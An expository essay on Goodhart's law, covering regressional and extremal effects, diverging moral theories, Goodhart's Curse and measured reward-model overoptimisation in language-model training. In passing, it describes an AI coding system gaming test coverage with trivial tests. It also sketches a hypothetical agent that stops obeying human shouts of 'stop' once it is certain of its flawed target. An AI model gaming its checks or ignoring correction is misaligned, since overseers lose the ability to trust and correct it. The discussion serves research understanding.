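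The true reward can fall only if θ is larger than α. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the steepest path, so α never increases either. Each new face is therefore at least as risky as the one before. This explains why harder optimisation makes a decline more likely, and why a proxy closer to the true reward is safer. The relationship between the two rewards can stay the same throughout, while only the set of available moves changes.

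They tested how common the decline is in simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, paths beside a cliff, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Since they computed the policies from full knowledge of the environment, noisy learning can't explain the declines.

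The 19.3% counts any decline, however small, and depends on the mix of proxies, which ranged from nearly perfect to unrelated, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Still, the result shows that a decline can occur without a specially constructed example. Karwowski and colleagues also use the geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early.

A small difference between the rewards doesn't guarantee a small angle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a goal that gives a large reward M, and another state that is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the program spends a very long time in a neutral state. Suppose the whole cycle takes a thousand steps, so the goal adds an average of M/1000 per step. If a proxy mistakenly gives the useful state a reward of M/20, staying there forever earns about fifty times as much proxy reward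 per step as repeatedly reaching the goal. The error is only a twentieth of the largest reward, but the program can collect it at every step.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a more abstract version of this rise and fall. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, maximising it leads to catastrophe when the agent is capable enough. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that a sufficiently limited agent can maximise to improve on the present state. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

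### Telling a curve from noise

Garrabrant separates the two effects by considering a multivariate normal distribution, which has no boundary. The regressional effect remains, because the case with the highest U still tends to have a lower V. The extremal effect vanishes, because the trend line continues forever. This defines the difference well, but a selector can't remove real-world boundaries to see what changes.

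Two small datasets show the practical difficulty. In one, V is 0.8U plus noise. In the other, V is 0.85U − 0.02U³ plus the same noise, so the trend bends slightly.

| Proxy U | V with a straight trend | V with a slight curve |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
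| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The correlation between U and V is 0.90 in both datasets, and the best straight line through each has a slope of about 0.8. The next table extends the two formulas to higher scores, without the noise.

| Proxy U | Average V with a straight trend | Average V with a slight curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 5.6 | −0.9 |

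When the trend is straight, V is on average a fifth lower than U at every level, so multiplying each score by 0.8 corrects for the gap. The same correction is fine for ordinary scores in the curved dataset, but at U = 6 it predicts 4.8, while the average V is 0.8.

If U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an analyst would need about 800 ordinary cases for an 80% chance of detecting the curve with a standard test. A single case at U = 6 would be nearly enough to tell which prediction is right, because the two predictions differ there by eight standard deviations of the noise. So if a selector plans to choose extreme cases, checking the true value of a few of them is far more informative than collecting more ordinary data.

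Such a check is less decisive if errors have heavy tails. One bad result might then be bad luck, and the average V can fall at high scores even though V and the error are independent. Measuring the proxy again can help. If the high scores came from luck that varies between measurements, most of them will drop the second time. If they came from a fixed feature of the cases, they will stay high, and a second measurement of the same kind won't reveal the error. A repeated high score doesn't prove that the relationship has changed, because an error can be stable without depending on V, as when a student's knack for exams raises their score in both sittings.

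A clearer sign is that cases above a high cut-off have a lower average V than unselected cases, which independent errors can't cause. This would happen above U = 7 in the curved dataset.

### A recommender that fits neither category well

A borderline case is the simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which the recommendation algorithm with the highest proxy score did very badly. Items and the user's taste are both numbers. The algorithm recommends one item at each of 100 steps, and the user's taste starts at 0.2 and drifts towards the average of the items seen so far. The user says only whether the next item should be higher or lower, and the algorithm moves that way by ω/t, where t is the step number and ω is a setting that differs between versions of the algorithm.

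If d is the gap between an item and the user's current taste, the user's satisfaction with that item is

1/(0.00001 + d²)

A version's score is the total over all 100 steps. The proxy and the true value use the same formula, but they differ in how quickly the user's taste drifts. The proxy gives the original taste the weight of 50 items, when its real weight is five. After 100 steps, the original taste should make up about 5% of the user's current taste, but in the proxy it makes up a third.

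Of the 100,000 versions, the one with the highest true value had ω = 0.31. The one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had ω = 0.19 and a true value of 986, less than 2% of the best version's.

This looks like model insufficiency, because nothing is random once ω is fixed. The proxy is a formula with one wrong number in it, so repeating the measurement would give the same wrong answer. But selection led to extreme scores without leading to unusual settings. The values 0.19 and 0.31 are at roughly the 29th and 35th percentiles of the distribution that El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew from.

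The scoring formula probably explains much of the gap. A perfect match at a single step scores 100,000, more than the best version earned in all 100 steps, while a miss by 0.1 scores only about 100. A version's total can therefore depend on one or two near-exact matches to the user's taste, and a small mistake about that taste can turn such a match into a miss. A true value of 986 means no item came within 0.03 of the user's taste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the error seems to have a heavy tail, as one would expect with such a formula. A smoother score might well have made the gap much smaller.

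The simulation also partly resembles the causal effect, since the recommendations themselves change the user's taste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude more generally that tests on a fixed dataset miss how an algorithm changes its own future data after release.

### Disputes about the categories

Some readers doubted that the extremal effect is separate from the regressional one, and one asked Garrabrant whether it was just a special case in which the ellipse of the scatter plot becomes a circle. Garrabrant answered that it was not, although the two can't be completely separated because the regressional effect is always present. In a plain normal distribution, selecting harder only fails to find the best case, whereas with a boundary it eventually makes the result worse.

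Another writer applied the taxonomy to the habit of trusting people who agree with us. In ordinary life, this habit makes us give too much weight to friends who share our background or people we have some power over. At the extremes, the person who agrees with us most would be an exact copy of ourselves, or a subject of a small country where we are the dictator. The writer thought these were the same errors on a much larger scale, yet kept separate labels for the ordinary and extreme cases because most people can use a warning about friends but not one about becoming a dictator. On this view, the line between the effects depends on what people have experienced.

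No particular amount of curvature marks the start of the extremal effect. In the curved dataset, the average V peaks at about U = 3.8, but if the coefficient on U³ were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the peak would be at about 12 and the trend would be straight for most purposes. The remedies still differ, because someone facing ordinary noise should choose the highest score and lower their expectations, while someone facing a curve should choose a less extreme case.

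The critic who doubted that the regressional effect is a case of Goodhart's law proposed using the name only for failures that go beyond the unavoidable loss from an imperfect correlation. Under this definition, the regressional effect counts when the error's tail is heavy enough to bend the trend line, but not when the errors are normally distributed. This seems better than including or excluding every case, since someone selecting on a proxy mostly needs to know whether the old relationship still holds.

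Another reader objected to the sugar example. The reader argued that a modern snack cake would have benefited our ancestors, so their taste for sugar was an accurate guide to calories, and that the problem is that calories stop being good for us beyond a certain point. The reader suggested artificial sweeteners as a better example because they break the link between sweetness and calories. Garrabrant replied that sugar was meant as a proxy for what is good for us. He added that a mismatch between old and new conditions is Goodhart's law only when the conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone has been optimising it. By this standard, a wind gauge that fails in a hurricane is an example of Goodhart's law only if someone was looking for the places with the highest readings.

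Other researchers have since used these labels differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI systems that earn reward in unintended ways, defines the regressional type as a correlation that holds in training and degrades under optimisation, which is close to Garrabrant's extremal type. It defines the extremal type as the point past which more optimisation makes things worse. One of its examples is a coding system that must maximise test coverage and writes trivial tests that run every line without checking the logic. In Garrabrant's terms this is at least partly causal, since the system raises the coverage figure directly without improving the code. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which definitions each one uses.

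Majka and El-Mhamdi sort cases by what happens to V rather than by mechanism. Their categories are more precise and apply to cases like the recommender, but they can't guide a choice of remedy. For example, V rises and then returns to its average in both the circle model and the model with independent heavy-tailed errors, but a second measurement with a fresh error would help only in the heavy-tailed model.

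Mateusz, whose post presents work at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, examines the causes further by describing a selector's beliefs as a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. The selector may be wrong about which variables influence each other (structure), by what formula (function), or how the random parts behave (randomness). Each mistake may arise because the selector learned something false, the world has changed since, or the selector's own action changed it, giving nine combinations.

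In this scheme, the extremal effect is mostly an error of function, and the regressional effect is closest to an error of randomness. Mateusz defines a Goodhart failure as a disappointing result where, in hindsight, we should have acted differently. Additive noise doesn't change which action is best, so ordinary regression to the mean is not a failure by this definition. This supports the critic who wanted to leave it out.

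The scheme is too broad. Its examples of functional errors include the old advice to keep small children away from allergens, which had the opposite of its intended effect, and the belief before Kepler that planets move in circles at constant speed. The advice at least guided people's actions, but nobody was selecting anything based on planetary orbits, so the second example is just a false belief. The scheme is more useful as a checklist for someone about to act on a proxy, since each of its nine combinations is a different thing to check.

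## Concepts and moral theories that agree on ordinary cases

In all the cases so far, the selector knew what the true value was, at least in principle. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the goal itself can turn out to be several different things. A word like "happiness" covers several things that usually go together, so people can use it for years without deciding which of them they mean, and the differences matter only when people compare extreme cases.

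Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from examples. A rich man with a loving family is happy, and a prisoner in constant pain is unhappy. These examples fit both a definition based on how people rate their lives and one based on how often they feel joy. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and never notice, because they agree about almost everyone they meet.

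### Which country is happiest?

His evidence is that different countries lead on different measures. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion, and African countries rank highest on meaning. He adds that Australia does well on low depression. Most of this matches Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*, which names Paraguay, Guatemala and Costa Rica for positive emotion and Togo and Senegal for meaning, but does not mention Australia.

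Newer data partly support this picture. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* ranks Finland first on life ratings for the ninth year running, but Costa Rica, which Alexander contrasted with Finland, has risen to fourth. Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* reports that in 2024 surveys, Denmark had the largest share of people who felt enjoyment during much of the previous day (93%), just ahead of Paraguay and Indonesia.

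The Global Flourishing Study allows a cleaner comparison because the same people, about 200,000 of them, answered all the questions. The table shows how six of its 22 countries rank. The first three columns come from *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*. The "ladder" is the question used in the World Happiness Report, which asks people to place themselves between their worst and best possible lives.

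| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness | Purpose in life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sweden | 2 | 9 | 11 | below 15 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Philippines | 14 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Kenya | 19 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Egypt | 21 | 3 | 21 | 10 |

Translation and survey-answering habits probably explain some of these differences. The questions may also prompt different thoughts. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) cites qualitative research suggesting that people answering the ladder question think mainly about money and status.

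Across the 22 countries, the average ladder and life satisfaction scores correlate at 0.65 and put 168 of the 231 pairs of countries (73%) in the same order. People who combine the two measures in different proportions will agree on more pairs. In a normal model with this correlation, someone who weights them 60:40 and someone who weights them 40:60 would agree on about 94% of pairs.

People who weight the ladder and satisfaction scores differently can still disagree about which country is happiest. Israel averages 7.33 on the ladder and 7.47 on satisfaction, while Indonesia averages 6.97 and 7.99. Israel comes out happier if the ladder gets more than 59% of the weight, and Indonesia does if it gets less. Either way, Turkey is far below both, with 5.18 and 5.19.

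The top countries on one measure usually do fairly well on others. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* finds a correlation of 0.75 across 162 countries between the ladder and a broader index of flourishing. The top three countries on the ladder, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, came 13th, 22nd and 12th on the index. A normal model would put them at roughly 5th, 8th and 10th, with wide scatter, so this looks like ordinary regression to the mean.

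Meaning in life does not fit the pattern. Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023), in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, reviewed 171 findings and concluded that individuals who see more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied, but that the correlation across nations appears to be negative. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports a national correlation of −0.33 in a large Gallup-based comparison. The correlation can be positive among individuals and negative across nations if, for example, religion adds meaning and poorer countries are more religious. When two measures are negatively correlated, we should expect different countries to lead on each, so the African countries are a poor example of correlated measures diverging at the extremes.

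The blog post *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* goes further and claims that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated in individual lives too, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. Its evidence is a stressed chief executive and a soldier's memories of Vietnam. Surveys suggest the opposite. Padgett and colleagues found that life satisfaction correlates with meaning at 0.52 on average within countries. The critic's stronger objection is that nobody can examine all the ways to live, so anyone can pick examples that suit a preferred story.

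### From happiness to ethics

Alexander's main subject is morality. Almost every moral theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, partly because people would reject a theory that didn't. But taken to their extremes, the theories recommend very different worlds. In his caricatures, utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, ends with a universe full of rats on heroin, a religious morality with everyone singing hymns forever, and an ethics of strict rules with everyone a libertarian. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track through the city and under the bay, so it doesn't matter which one you take on that stretch, but then they split and run to opposite ends of the map.

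A small model shows how complete the split can be. Take two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts pleasure and one that counts how far people get what they want. Suppose a society has resources R, and each unit spent on ordinary goods such as food, medicine and company produces one unit of pleasure and one unit of satisfied preferences. Then someone invents a way to stimulate the brain directly. It produces 50 units of pleasure per unit of resources but satisfies no preferences, because people don't want to live that way. If a fraction x of resources goes to the new technology,

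pleasure = R(1 − x) + 50Rx

satisfied preferences = R(1 − x)

Before the invention, x is 0 and the two totals are equal, so their correlation is exactly 1 and no data from that period could show which theory a person held. After it, anyone who maximises pleasure sets x to 1 and gets 50R units of pleasure and no satisfied preferences, while anyone who maximises satisfied preferences leaves x at 0. If pleasure is the proxy U for satisfied preferences V, the error X is 50Rx, which was zero in every case anyone had observed. The figure of 50 is made up, but any yield above one gives the same two optima.

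If the preferences of newly created beings count, the easiest way to raise the total number of satisfied preferences may be to create vast numbers of simple minds that want only something trivial, such as the continued existence of a particular pebble. Most people who care about satisfying preferences do not mean this.

Alexander adds that this conflict also occurs within individuals. Someone whose moral sense developed in cases where the theories agreed wants to follow all of them. When the theories diverge, every option violates something that person cares about, so each one seems repugnant.

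### Goodhart's Curse

A cautious person might never go near such extremes, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that a powerful optimiser would tend to end up there. He coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value is usually overestimated. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that an agent maximising U, an estimate of what people value (V), will in effect seek out places where U is higher than V, even if it has no ill will, because very high values of U are unusually likely to be errors.

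The article's arithmetic example has five actions worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2, and five actions worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal errors, and shrinking the noisy estimates would fix it.

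Yudkowsky's main addition is that shrinkage, the proposed fix, can fail too. It needs a prior and an estimate of how large the errors are, and both can be wrong somewhere. An agent that searches a wide enough range of options is likely to find the places where they are wrong. The same applies to any other safeguard that someone has to define. An agent that improves a plan step by step, instead of searching through a list of options, will also move towards plans whose value is overestimated.

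An obvious reply is to have the agent treat U as a provisional estimate and keep learning. The article answers by distinguishing the current estimate U, the formal target T that the agent's designers wrote down, and the true value V. The error then has two parts:

X = (U − T) + (T − V)

Learning shrinks U − T but can't shrink T − V, which is a mistake in the definition of what to learn.

Suppose the designers define T as whatever human brains most want. Early on, the agent knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about T and obeys. Later it studies brains in detail and concludes that T is best satisfied by giving everyone heroin. It is now certain about T, so it learns nothing new from further shouting. Its early uncertainty had protected people from the bad definition, and learning removed that protection.

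Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If no evidence can change the agent's estimate of T, shouting can't change it either. If the agent avoids everything that might be bad, it may never act. Its programmers will then be tempted to add exceptions for cases that look safe, which gives the search new flaws to find.

The argument does not establish how large the errors will be. The article concedes that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse, and that with two correlated normal variables, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best strategy. Theorems about light and heavy tails have since supplied some of these conditions. The article also describes an asymmetry: a system that maximised human happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but one that maximised smiles might make tiny molecular smiley faces and no happiness. The same asymmetry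 holds for the two utilitarians, since the best world for preferences contains an ordinary amount of pleasure, while the best world for pleasure satisfies no preferences.

### How much of the statistics carries over

The result that a shared winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows assumes random draws from a fixed distribution, but neither moral theories nor the worlds they rank are random draws. The correlation between two theories also depends on which worlds we include, so no single number measures how well utilitarianism, for example, agrees with an ethics of rules. In the model with the new technology, pleasure and satisfied preferences correlate at 1 if only R varies and at −1 if only x varies.

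A weaker claim does carry over to moral theories. When two rankings differ at all and there are very many options, we have no reason to expect the same option to come first on both. Because this claim is only about rankings, it also applies to moral views that don't give numerical scores. The critical blog post mentions sins so grave that no amount of good can outweigh them, although its author later decided that this wasn't a good argument against Alexander.

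In the normal model, the winner on one measure is usually close to the top on the other, as with Denmark and Finland. This mild result doesn't carry over to moral theories. Alexander doubted that they form an ellipse, since a religious person would see a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination rather than a second choice. The divergence here comes from the extremal effect, in which selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds.

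*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Human judgement also can't be trusted outside the familiar range, so a system that copied it perfectly couldn't be trusted there either.

Philosophers test moral theories against familiar cases and revise or drop those that fail. The theories' agreement on these cases is therefore partly a result of this filtering and gives little reason to expect agreement elsewhere. Alexander also overstates how much the theories agree in ordinary life. People have long disagreed about abortion and eating meat, neither of which depends on futuristic technology.

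Alexander says this is a problem only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of morality, and that someone who believes in objective moral facts can simply do what is right. But the problem seems to affect that person too, because they still have to find out what is right, and the intuitions they can use as evidence also come from ordinary cases.

Whether there is one true value affects the remedy. *Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral theories as different approximations to a common objective, made by agents with limited capacity to reason. If that is right, each theory is a proxy with its own error, and combining several might cancel some of the errors, as averaging two exam results does. But if people have different goals, averaging the theories produces a compromise rather than a better estimate.

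### What to do when the theories split

Committing to one theory has the advantage of consistency. If our sense of repugnance comes only from familiar cases, perhaps we should ignore it in unfamiliar ones. But if the theory is wrong, we can lose everything of value. In the model, this happens to a society that maximises pleasure and later realises that preferences were what mattered. A society that wrongly refuses the technology misses out on 98% of the possible pleasure.

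Giving weight to several theories sounds safer, but simple averaging does not guarantee a compromise. If pleasure has weight w and satisfied preferences 1 − w, the weighted total is

R(1 − x) + 50wRx

This rises with x whenever w is above 2%. Someone who is 97% confident that preferences are what matters would still put all resources into the technology. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives a similar example with a firefighting robot choosing between two rooms. A theory the robot has very little confidence in determines its choice, because that theory's scores are so much larger than the other's.

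Rescaling the two totals so that each runs from 0 to 1 prevents this, but then the theory with more weight gets everything. Multiplying the totals instead of adding them produces a compromise. With equal weights, 49% of the resources go to the technology, and each theory gets about half of its maximum. People who hate the technology would be unlikely to consider that a good compromise.

Voting between theories creates another problem, because the result can depend on how finely someone divides the theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates this with the choice of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Suppose an agent has 60% confidence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting it, and 40% in an ethics of duty, which forbids it. Each theory has a voting budget equal to its share of confidence, and casting votes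 uses up the square of their number, so a theory can cast as many votes as the square root of its budget. Diverting wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. But if we count the ethics of duty as two variants with 20% each, they cast 0.89 votes between them and win. The paper therefore uses a different voting rule, which avoids the problem as long as the variants have the same preferences.

Staying where the theories agree avoids having to choose between them. It still allows progress, since in the model both kinds of utilitarian want R to grow. It does give up any large benefit outside the shared region, and someone has to specify where that region ends. *Goodhart's Curse* recommends approaches like this, such as keeping to strategies similar to ones people have already approved, but warns that a strong optimiser may exploit any flaw in the definition of "similar".

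The range of cases on which moral theories agree can also shrink. Alexander gives the example of creating people. While people are hard to create or destroy, utilitarians can mostly ignore whether it is better to add happy lives or to prevent unhappy ones. If it became easy, one kind of utilitarian would want as many people as possible and another would want none, so keeping the population as it was would satisfy neither.

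## Measured divergence in AI training and sampling

Moral theories rarely give numerical scores, so nobody can plot how quickly they diverge. AI researchers can plot divergence because they often train language models on a reward model's score, which is a numerical proxy for human judgement.

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to predict the choices. It can then give any answer a score U, including the millions that nobody has time to read. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

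1/(1 + e^(U_B − U_A))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time.

Developers select on this score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and software keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

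### Selection pressure in nats

In best-of-n sampling, n itself measures selection pressure. Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers compare the distribution P of the trained model's answers with the reference distribution Q that it started from. The KL divergence between them is

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible answer x and the unit is the nat. If training changed nothing, the divergence is 0. If the model now gives only answers that used to make up a thousandth of its output, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

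The figure for best-of-n follows from ranks alone. Let u be an answer's rank on the proxy, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Before selection, every u is equally likely. The best of n answers has rank u if one answer has that rank and the other n − 1 are lower, so its density is nu^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density among selected answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so

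KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, regardless of the reward model's quality. If answers can tie, the formula is only an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of 0 for any n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) credits the upper bound to Beirami and colleagues.

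Researchers usually plot results against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Raising the average of a normal variable by m standard deviations, without changing its spread, gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a rise of √(2K) standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when V is normal, no way of choosing answers can raise its average by more than this for the same divergence. If the proxy's error is also ordinary noise, V should rise in almost a straight line as d increases. For best-of-n, the slope is about 1.3r standard deviations of V per unit of d, where r is the correlation between U and V.

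### The founding experiment

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of selection pressure, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They treated its score as the true value V.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold scores of the resulting answers. They shifted and scaled the gold score, V, so that the original language model's answers had an average of 0 and a standard deviation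 of 1.

As selection became harder, U kept rising, while V rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they already had. The second curve can't be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

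The following table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

V peaks at d = α/(2β), which is near n = 150 here, and returns to 0 at twice that value of d. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, V reaches 0 at four times the KL divergence of the peak, or about 24 million candidates. V therefore falls slowly as candidates are added. In the reinforcement learning curve, V returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

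Larger proxies did better. With both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to V.

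The size of the language model under selection mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between U and V was also nearly the same.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

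| Candidates (n) | Selected answer | Proxy U | Gold score V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scored the pothole above the sponge. But its score, which serves as V here, is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment measures the gap between two models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any further gap between the labels and what people want.

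### The first term and the bend

Gao and colleagues connect the two terms of each curve to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. With ordinary noise, V rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in U, which is the regressional effect. Since U rises roughly in proportion to d, they interpret α as the part of U's slope that remains after the regressional loss. α should therefore be closer to the slope of U when the proxy is better.

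If the true score were always a fixed share of the proxy score, it would keep rising with the proxy and never peak, so something else must cause the bend. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly the extremal effect. The proxy was trained on ordinary answers, and selection leads to answers unlike them. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Under this explanation, a larger proxy has a smaller β because it generalises better to unfamiliar answers.

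The interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Gao and colleagues note that a different kind of noise could also explain the peak. Independent heavy-tailed errors would produce one, but they can't push V below its unselected average. A drop below that average is therefore better evidence for the extremal explanation than a peak, and some later experiments test for it.

The proposed explanation for α and β also assumes that KL divergence measures selection pressure in the same way throughout training. This seems to work well within one method, but the two methods use KL divergence very differently. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows roughly as ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needs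 many more nats of divergence to reach the same V, and many more to make V fall.

Plotting V against U makes the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning then reaches a higher peak. KL divergence can rise without any selection on the proxy, for example when training changes a model's style in ways that affect neither U nor V. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare selection pressure between methods.

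*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true value, Gao's reinforcement learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning curve. The rise and fall is well established, but the data barely distinguish these last two formulas.

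### More data, more slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, which allows selection of up to 8 nats.

Each proxy's peak V, the highest V it reached at any n, grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak V, compared with 57% for a formula linear in M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase would add only about three quarters as much.

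The square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. A formula with ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and did slightly better when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

They also offer an explanation. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and nobody can use it to choose among answers it says nothing about. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in V is at most

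σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of V. Beyond a divergence of about ln(pM), extra selection pressure buys almost nothing. But this explains only why V stops rising. In the model behind the proof, the ideal proxy is the best estimate of V given the data, and selecting harder on it never lowers the expected V. A fall in V must come from the ways in which a trained proxy differs from that ideal. The model also assumes that V is normal, whereas the gold scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined had a longer tail on the low side.

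### Where best-of-n starts to hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the hacking threshold, their name for the peak after which V falls even though U and the KL divergence keep rising. In one test, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set V equal to the proxy U, except among the top-scoring answers, where V fell as U rose. When this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, best-of-n was already about 10% worse at n = 50 than a tuned, gentler form of selection. The loss appears this early because the highest-scoring of 50 answers comes from the top 5% more than nine times in ten.

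A repeat of the test used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and a gold model trained on human preferences. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true value V rose to a peak and then fell as selection became stronger. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered V from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

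Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average V under best-of-n sampling either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the average V is 0.5 for the bottom 90% of answers by proxy, 1 between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, 0 from there to the top millionth, and 1 within the top millionth. Best-of-n then gives an average V of 0.55 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 100, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and almost 1 at n = 10 million. *Whether or Where?* proves a more careful version, in which the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the curve of average V against proxy rank. It is still natural to expect a single peak when a proxy goes wrong only at the top.

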